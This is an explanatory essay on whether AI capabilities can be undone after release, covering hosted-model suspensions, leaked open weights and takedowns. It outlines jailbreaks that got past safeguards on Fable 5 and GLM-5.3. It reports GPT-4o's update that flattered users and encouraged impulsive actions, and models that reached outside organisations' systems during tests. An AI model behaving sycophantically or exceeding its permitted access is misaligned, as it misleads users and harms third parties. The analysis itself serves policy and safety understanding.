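# Can an AI capability be rolled back after it has spread?

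## What it would mean to roll back a capability

Rolling back an AI capability means undoing a gain in what people can do with AI after that gain has begun to spread. New models regularly let people do tasks that they could not do with earlier models, or could do only at much greater cost. Most of these gains are welcome, but some also help attackers, and a developer or government may decide weeks or months after a release that the world was better off without a particular gain. Whether anyone can still act on that decision depends on where the model has spread by then and on what exactly they want to undo.

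A current AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. The developer trains the model by running it on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights a little each time, until they hold whatever the model has learned. The weights fit in a file. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Running a model means loading its file onto suitable chips and giving the model text, which costs far less than training. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on governing the most advanced models, put the cost of creating one at tens of millions of dollars and concluded that many more actors can afford to misuse such a model than to create one.

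Developers offer models in two main ways. Users of a hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, send requests over a network to computers run by the developer or its cloud partners, and never have access to the weights. The developer can watch for misuse and, as *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out, can block a user at any time. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it.

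People largely agree that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, though they dispute what follows from this. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, studied open weights under a 2023 executive order and concluded that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access to the weights" or moderate what people do with them. A platform such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can still share it elsewhere. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, supports open weights but acknowledges that modified versions of released models are "difficult to trace or reverse".

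### A capability is not a file

A capability is what a given actor can do with a model, tools, money and time, so deleting the model file does not necessarily undo it.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the ability of a model it had announced that April to find flaws in software. The testers put a program and its source code in an isolated container, then gave the model a coding tool and a paragraph essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, formed a guess, ran the program to check it and wrote a report. Many copies ran in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to hold bugs. Another copy then filtered out reports that were correct but trivial, and human professionals validated the most severe findings before Anthropic told the software's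 maintainers.

A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is a fairer measure of what it cost to find the flaw.

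Anthropic's ability to find and exploit software flaws that spring therefore depended on the model's weights, the software around them, some thousands of dollars of computing, and people who could tell a serious flaw from a curiosity. Losing any one of these would make the work harder. The need for such people had shrunk, however. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that let an outsider run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete working exploit (a program that makes use of a flaw) the next morning. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic says the latest models have sharply reduced the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit flaws.

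The same model file is also more useful to some people than to others, because running it can take expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that loading Llama 3.1 405B, even in compressed form, takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 without servers. Renting is often easier, and some small models derived from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 run on a personal computer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes a similar point about Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights that anyone could download from 27 July 2026. What a small hospital or a national laboratory can run depends on memory, chips, integration work and whether smaller derivatives exist. The paper therefore proposes recording, for every model, the date when a particular kind of actor could deploy it, separately from the dates of announcement, hosted access and publication of the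 weights.

As training methods improve, reaching a given level of performance takes less computing. In the simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the largest investor gets a capability first, an actor with a moderate budget gets it later, and an individual gets it last. If they each get it at a different time, rolling it back will also mean something different for each of them.

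### Three levels and one test

People who talk of undoing a release may have any of three things in mind:

1. Access rollback: stopping people from using a particular model.
2. Copy rollback: removing every usable copy of the model's weights.
3. Capability rollback: returning a given actor to the cost and difficulty the task had before the gain.

Cutting off access to a model, deleting every copy of it and eliminating the capability are different outcomes. A developer can switch a model off for all its customers but keep the weights. Every copy of a model could be deleted while a rival model does the same job. Copies can also survive even though most people cannot use them. NTIA notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand can be served on the operator.

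One test covers all three. Name an actor and a task, and ask what the task would cost that actor, in money and in time, after the rollback, compared with before the gain. Write B for the cost before the gain, G for the cost with the new model and R for the cost after the rollback. The share of the gain undone is then

(R − G) / (B − G)

which is 0 if the rollback changed nothing for that actor and 1 if the actor is back at the start. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small criminal group would once have paid $100,000 for a working exploit and gets one for $1,000 with a new model. Somebody switches the model off, and the group moves to a slightly worse one and pays $2,000. Its price has doubled, and the rollback has undone about 1% of the gain.

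The added time has to be assessed separately, and the result can be different. If a fallback model takes three days to do what used to take one night, the delay matters little to a patient thief but a lot to someone who has to finish before a software update.

The test is crude. B is often a guess, because a task that an actor could not do has no price. R falls as other models catch up, so any answer needs a date.

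### The flaw-finder, level by level

The first level can work very well. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts how Anthropic disabled Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026 after an export-control directive. Every customer lost access at once. These were hosted models, so copy rollback was not at issue. A developer whose weights have never leaked can also achieve copy rollback by deleting its own files.

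How much capability the switch-off removed depends on which other models attackers could use. Four days after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it and reported in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that its cyber capabilities were level with those of Opus 4.6, the model that had nearly always failed to write the Firefox exploits. An attacker who could use only GLM-5.2 would therefore have lost a good part of the gain. An attacker who could get past the safeguards on another company's hosted model might have lost much less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview accounted for some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen.

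This did not last. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company planned to hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but outside results agree with theirs about what the model can do. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet shipped to users. The model used about $1,000 of computing to build an attack that could read the files of anyone who loaded a web page, and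 Anthropic cannot change that cost by switching off its own models.

Working from a published fix is a different task from finding an unknown flaw in OpenBSD, so a low price for the first does not show that the second is also cheap. A closer match for the suspended models did arrive in November, however, when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were released. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three simulated networks built for testing attacks. If the June switch-off had been permanent, it would still count as a complete access rollback, but by this measure the capability rollback would have lasted about five months, and less for an attacker who could already do what they needed with GLM-5.3.

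Five months fits the general pattern. AISI estimated in July that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The substitute may also be cheaper than the original. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and, at advertised prices, $6.12 with GLM-5.2. For those tasks, R has dropped below G, and an actor who loses Opus 4.6 and waits for GLM-5.2 ends up better off than before the rollback.

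No level of rollback undoes harm already done. Attackers still have the passwords they stole. An exploit is a separate program that keeps working after the model that wrote it is gone, and a list of unpatched flaws stays useful until somebody patches them. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Carlini and colleagues had found. The benefits also persist, since a flaw that a defender found with the model and fixed stays fixed.

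### Routes of spread and the idea of a reversibility requirement

A capability spreads beyond its first developer in three ways. Some people copy the model's weights after a release or a leak and run the model elsewhere. Others train a second model on the outputs of the first, which is called distillation. Distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, as Anthropic stressed in a statement on open-weight models in July 2026. Still others learn the methods from published work and build their own model.

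A reversibility requirement is a rule that lets a developer deploy a model only if someone can undo the deployment to a stated degree. (In work on AI agents "reversibility" more often refers to undoing a single action, such as an agent's deletion of a file, which is a separate problem.)

Rolling back a capability is under discussion largely because evidence about a model comes late. NTIA observed that most research on the dangers of open models uses models that developers have already released, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may appear only once it is hard to "un-release". AISI describes the open release of a model with dangerous capabilities as creating "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Most proposals would address this by deciding earlier whether to restrict a model. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, would tie the degree of openness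 to demonstrated safety. In its July statement, Anthropic rejects a ban on open weights and calls for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let governments block or deter dangerous deployments.

There are real objections to restricting open-weight releases. The essay *Responsibility follows control*, on the site dri.es, accepts irreversibility as the strongest argument for restricting a release but still asks for extraordinary evidence before anyone blocks one. The signatories of the Microsoft letter argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. Customers also want the permanence that worries regulators. AISI counts it as a benefit of open weights that users get a dependable base no provider can change or withdraw. A hospital that builds on a downloaded model will not lose it overnight, as Anthropic's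 customers lost theirs in June, but a rule strict enough to guarantee recall would remove that assurance.

Much also depends on whether such a rule applies to access, copies or the capability itself. A hosted model meets an access requirement almost by default, while an ordinary open-weight release cannot meet a requirement that covers copies. A developer can promise little about the capability itself, because the cost of doing a task after the rollback depends mostly on what other developers have released by then.

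## Switching off a model that its developer still hosts

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in one evening in June 2026. Withdrawing a hosted model can take much longer when users object, as OpenAI found with one of its ChatGPT models.

### The steps of a withdrawal

To use a hosted model, the user's software sends the developer's servers the text, the name of the model and a key that identifies the account. The servers check the key, look up the name and forward the request to machines that have that model's weights in memory. The answer comes back the same way.

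The developer can cut off access to a hosted model for one account or for everyone. In spring 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to end a global telecommunications company's access to Claude Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company did so quickly. To withdraw the model altogether, the developer stops forwarding any request that names it. The machines that ran it can then run something else. The weights file stays where it was unless somebody deletes it, so restoring the model mostly means loading it again.

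Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud platforms, and each has to shut off that access separately. Companies that have built products on the model then have to remove it as an option and find a replacement.

Anthropic's status page announced the suspension of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June, at 8:50 pm Eastern time, according to the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's cloud division followed, apparently at 9:26 pm, with a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the notice. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a public weblog, still had access to Fable 5 at 9:01 pm and set up a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. The thirty-sixth greeting got a reply,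 but the thirty-seventh, at 9:59 pm, got an error message with an instruction to use an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

How smoothly companies using Fable 5 fell back to an older model depended on their own engineering. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, switched its customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8 (Pulsetic, *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596*, 2026). At GitLab, a platform for software developers, requests to Fable 5 kept failing until engineers removed the model from the company's systems. According to GitLab's *Duo* (2026), users then had to pick another model by hand. GitHub (2026), a rival platform, suspended Fable 5 throughout its coding assistant the same day and apologised for the disruption. A planned retirement disrupts customers much less. When GitHub (2026) decided to drop four other models that autumn, it gave customers about a month's notice and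 named a replacement for each.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards including classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that lets selected organisations find flaws in important software.

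Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) while testing Fable 5 that week. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

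On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 pm to give the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. Willison's script lost access four hours and 38 minutes later.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, wherever they were. US export rules can treat handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export, so the restriction reached foreign users in California and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it is unsettled whether using a hosted model counts as an export at all. A developer can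 withdraw a model from particular users only if it can identify them. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it could comply only by shutting out everyone, including Americans, whom Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed very little. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said this level of ability was "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Later in June, Anthropic reported tests in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities as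 Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic lists could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

The company ran these tests in its own defence, but they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

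Officials gave different reasons for the government's action. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about Fable 5. In NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, a senior White House official said export controls were "a last resort" after hours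 of begging the company to cooperate.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed partly about what to measure. Anthropic measured what this jailbreak had extracted from Fable 5, and it has the better evidence on that question. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none of them surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. That claim is about everything the model can do, including what a better jailbreak might release. Anthropic thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, though nobody had found one for Fable 5. Showing that Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit does not rule out the risk that a better jailbreak would release more from Fable 5.

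### What customers lost, and how the models came back

Anthropic's other models kept running, so a typical customer lost only Fable 5's advantages over Opus 4.8 and had the trouble of switching. GitHub had found in its own tests that Fable 5 did equivalent coding work with fewer steps and less text than earlier Opus-class models. A customer who used Fable 5 for coding could therefore continue the work on Opus 4.8, but with more steps and more text.

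Security teams complained the loudest. More than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google signed a letter asking the administration to lift the ban, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders". In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test defences before attackers caught up, and now had less time to do so.

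One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US. The San Jose company, which makes drafting software for lawyers and employs people in Canada, called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). In its complaint, quoted by TechSpot, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Fable 5 had been on sale for little more than three days when it was switched off, so it is hard to believe that a whole platform already depended on it. The company argued more plausibly that it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

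Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 US institutions could use it again, including major companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. This order makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model, because it could check a list of a hundred institutions but not the general public.

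On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Customers of the three cloud companies got it back soon after. Notion's users had been without it for nearly 19 days.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When a request is blocked, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining within days that the model had become more restricted. A host can therefore withdraw one use of a model and leave the rest available without changing the weights, but the block only affects people who have to go through the host's servers.

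### How much the suspension undid

The suspension was a complete access rollback that cut off even users Anthropic did not know about. Nobody seems to have asked for a copy rollback. Neither of Anthropic's announcements mentions deleting weights, and the company could hardly have restored the models in under three weeks without them. Deleting the weights would have meant clearing the cloud partners' machines as well as Anthropic's own. It would also have done little more to serve the government's immediate aim, since a foreign intelligence service could not use a model that nobody could reach unless it stole the weights. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, the lawyer Katherine Forrest (2026) warned at the time that withdrawing a model after release will not always work, particularly if it is open or its weights are otherwise known, but Anthropic did not have that difficulty.

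The effect of the suspension on capability depended on the task. It was about zero for the work in Amazon's report. If Haiku 4.5 writes the same exploit, producing it cost roughly as much after the switch-off as before, and perhaps less. The suspension could have mattered more for the harder attacks that Mythos was known for, but an outsider with Fable 5 first had to defeat its safeguards, and no public evidence shows that anyone had done so for attacks of that kind. Vetted defenders with Mythos 5 had the same abilities without most of those safeguards, so they probably lost more than any attacker did, unless the suspicion about a China-linked group was correct.

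### Reversing an update, and failing to retire a model

OpenAI had already shown how quickly a host can return to an earlier version when few people want the new one. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, making it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The Decoder (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that training had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings.

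OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model on 28 April. Free users had it by the next morning, and the company expected to finish with paying users later that day. The episode lasted about four days. OpenAI could switch back this quickly because it still had the earlier version. A developer that deleted each version when it released the next would have had to retrain the model or leave its users without one.

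Removing GPT-4o entirely was much harder, mainly because users objected. OpenAI took the model out of ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models. Some users had also become attached to GPT-4o and its eagerness to please, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

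OpenAI tried again to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Even then, some people began building substitutes, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company kept offering the model through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Anyone able to write a little code could therefore keep using GPT-4o.

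OpenAI could have switched GPT-4o off for good at any point in those six months, but it delayed because customers objected, and those customers mostly wanted a pleasant conversational partner. A developer withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks relied on would face stronger objections. Anthropic also kept Fable 5 running for hours under government pressure, until the letter came. A host's promise to withdraw a model on request is therefore less reliable than its technical ability to do so.

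### Outsiders inside a restricted model

Outsiders can gain access to a hosted model even when its developer restricts it to a few customers. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to about 40 companies. A handful of people in a private Discord chat were using it the same day, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. They reportedly used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story came out about two weeks later.

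The group was able to use the model, but nothing in that article suggests that the weights left Anthropic's control, although the headline calls this a leak. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, guessed that China must already have got in too, since a random online forum had managed it. He also said that the 40 companies probably had thousands of people with access between them, which made some leak nearly inevitable.

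A developer can easily shut out intruders like these once it knows about them, but until then it doesn't know which accounts to block. Withdrawing the model for everyone cuts off even intruders the developer hasn't identified. If the group had still had access to the newer models on 12 June, it would have lost them along with everyone else. Neither measure would have stopped the group from using a model whose weights it had copied. Switching off a model also doesn't recover the answers that outsiders have already saved, including any they plan to use to train another model.

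### What developers promise to withdraw, delete or keep

Since June, Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Jailbreaks are scored on how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use, how easily others could find them, and how far they take someone beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow. The bypass that set off the June order would score very low on that last measure. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak in active use against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it does not promise to take the model down.

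Developers' broader safety frameworks have sometimes gone further. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, provided for both access and copy rollback. Anthropic would replace a dangerous model with a less capable one if it could not make the model safe enough to offer, even with interim measures, and would delete the weights if it could not protect them adequately. It expected to need either step only rarely, and has since revised the policy. In its own 2025 framework, xAI, the developer of Grok, promised a temporary full shutdown of a system if keeping it running would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. Each company judges for itself whether its conditions have been met.

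However, Anthropic also promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value of old models to researchers and to users attached to them, and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally. It did not promise to keep the models available to customers, since each additional model costs money to run.

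Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its publicly released models helps with access rollback, because a developer that keeps its old weights can always return to an earlier model. It is harder to reconcile with a promise to delete weights that the company cannot protect. Fable 5 is a publicly released model, so if Anthropic judged its weights too dangerous to hold, it would have to break the preservation promise or make an exception to it. As long as the company keeps weights, it has to guard them, including those of models that no longer earn money.

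## Leaked and withdrawn weights: how copies spread and what takedowns achieve

A developer can eliminate a model by deleting its weights only if nobody else has a copy. Once outsiders have copies, they must all delete them too, and the developer rarely knows who they are. Companies and platforms have faced this problem several times since 2022. Their takedowns often made a model harder to find, but none is known to have removed every copy.

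### How one file becomes many

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can upload it to another website. This copy, called a mirror, works as well as the original. Some model-sharing sites also copy models from rival sites to fill out their catalogues.

Peer-to-peer sharing doesn't need a website to store the file. BitTorrent, the best-known system, splits a file into pieces, and everyone downloading it also passes on the pieces they already have. The link identifies the file by its contents rather than by where it is stored, so the file stays available as long as somebody shares it. NTIA describes BitTorrent as designed "specifically to evade control by one party". The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B this way. Volunteers now keep peer-to-peer archives of open models. On one of these archives, Pirate Face, many of the files on the front page had fewer than ten people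 sharing them.

Users also alter the file. Compression stores each weight less precisely, which lowers quality somewhat but lets the model run on a smaller machine. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at half a byte, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Further training produces either a complete new file or an adapter, a small add-on that records only the changes and needs the original model to work. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them.

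Many people get a model from one of these intermediaries and never visit the developer's page. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. For models created there between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads of any publisher, at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. The group mostly repackages other developers' models in compressed form.

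Some models have many descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the parent each uploader declared. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's original, five by further training and the rest by compression, and only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own. Some other families span nearly 40 generations. The true families are probably larger, since many uploaders never declare a parent.

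If IBM deleted its original page, the compressed versions would keep working, since each contains a slightly less precise copy of the whole model. Adapters would stop working for anyone who could not find the original elsewhere.

### What a fingerprint finds and misses

Model-sharing sites identify files by a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. Identical files always get the same code, whatever their names. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, so comparing codes can't show that two files are nearly the same.

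Fingerprints are very good for finding exact copies. A site that has the fingerprint of a withdrawn model can automatically check every upload against it. But the check misses altered copies, including compressed versions that do the same job, because compression changes almost every number in the file, and further training and merging change many of them.

To catch derivatives, a platform has to compare the weights themselves. Further training usually changes them only a little, so a derivative still resembles the model it came from. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a way to infer from the weights which model descends from which. The method assumes that researchers have every model in the tree and that each has exactly one parent. For a withdrawn model, the first assumption fails as soon as somebody trains a version in private and publishes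 only its descendants, and the second fails as soon as somebody merges two models.

Platforms can also rely on uploaders' descriptions of their models, but these get worse with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's. In about 15% of the 320,065 parent-child pairs they examined, the two models had different licences. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms. If a developer wrote a right of recall into its licence, many people using later derivatives might never have seen it.

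Changing the original model doesn't help either. If a developer uses unlearning to remove a dangerous skill from its own copy, everyone else's copies remain unchanged.

### Leaks and withdrawals from 2022 to 2024

In October 2022, intruders stole the image model of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-written stories and AI-generated pictures. The files were soon circulating on BitTorrent. NovelAI announced and investigated the breach but had no way to retrieve the copies. Hobbyists merged the model into others, and the resulting models spread under new names.

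Meta's LLaMA leaked through people to whom Meta had given access. On 24 February 2023, the company offered the model, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a BitTorrent link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan a week later, and users promptly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

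Meta responded with takedown requests, including a notice dated 20 March that asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl (Meta, 2023). Other users had copied the repository. Meta's agent reviewed what the notice calls a representative number of these copies and believed that all or most of them infringed too. On that basis, GitHub acted against the whole network of 403 repositories.

A single letter had therefore removed several hundred pages from one site, but it did not affect the copies on BitTorrent or on people's own disks. In June two US senators complained to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the full model had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The following month Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and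 most businesses to use, so even a complete recall of the first LLaMA would by then have taken very little away from anyone.

Mistral hardly tried to recall a leaked model. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu on Hugging Face, and people who tested it suspected that it was Mistral's. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. He commented on the page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but didn't demand the model's removal. Users converted the compressed files into a form they could train further and merge, and built other models from them.

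A group of researchers at Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 in April 2024, about a day after releasing it, saying they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the model and put it back online. Microsoft had little basis for objecting, because it had released the weights under a licence that let anyone redistribute them. A developer that has released a model under such a licence usually can't tell a website that the uploader had no right to share the file, as the owner of leaked weights can.

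The original page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face in late August 2024, almost two years after the model's release. Stanford researchers had found images of child sexual abuse in its training data, and campaigners had pressed Hugging Face to explain why it still offered the model. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the month before. Hugging Face said it had not removed the page. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway, the company that had published the model, removed the page and called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained.

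The campaigners were pleased, but IEEE Spectrum noted that the model was still on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, along with hundreds of derivatives. It was soon easy to find on Hugging Face again. When a user asked for access in the site's forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, someone replied with the address of another page that had the same content.

Figures from Longpre and colleagues suggest that a great many people found the substitutes. Two pages named after Stable Diffusion 1.5 accounted for 2.4% and 1.1% of all downloads of models created in the year from August 2024. Since Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, these were almost certainly re-uploads. Their combined share was larger than that of DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded single model in the group, which had 2.8%. Some of the downloads must come from software that fetches the model automatically,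 so the number of downloads doesn't show how many people used it. Even so, Runway's withdrawal seems to have done very little except change where people get the model.

### Leaks and withdrawals since 2025

No leading AI company is publicly known to have lost the weights of one of its most advanced hosted models in 2025 or 2026, though there have been other kinds of security failures. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that, during security testing, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code, which is separate from its weights.

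In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests, because somebody had left internet access on by mistake (Xinhua, *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models*, 2026). The models were running and reached those systems over a network, so the company could stop them by ending the tests. The lack of a known leak is only weak evidence that the weights have not been stolen, since a government that stole them would have strong reason to keep quiet.

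The best recent evidence on takedowns comes from much smaller models. In spring 2025 Civitai tightened its rules twice under pressure from payment companies, and in May it announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Most of these depicted women, and people had used them to make nonconsensual sexual images. Civitai gave uploaders short notice before deleting at least 50,000 of these models, and users were already organising on the chat service Discord to save what they could. They moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

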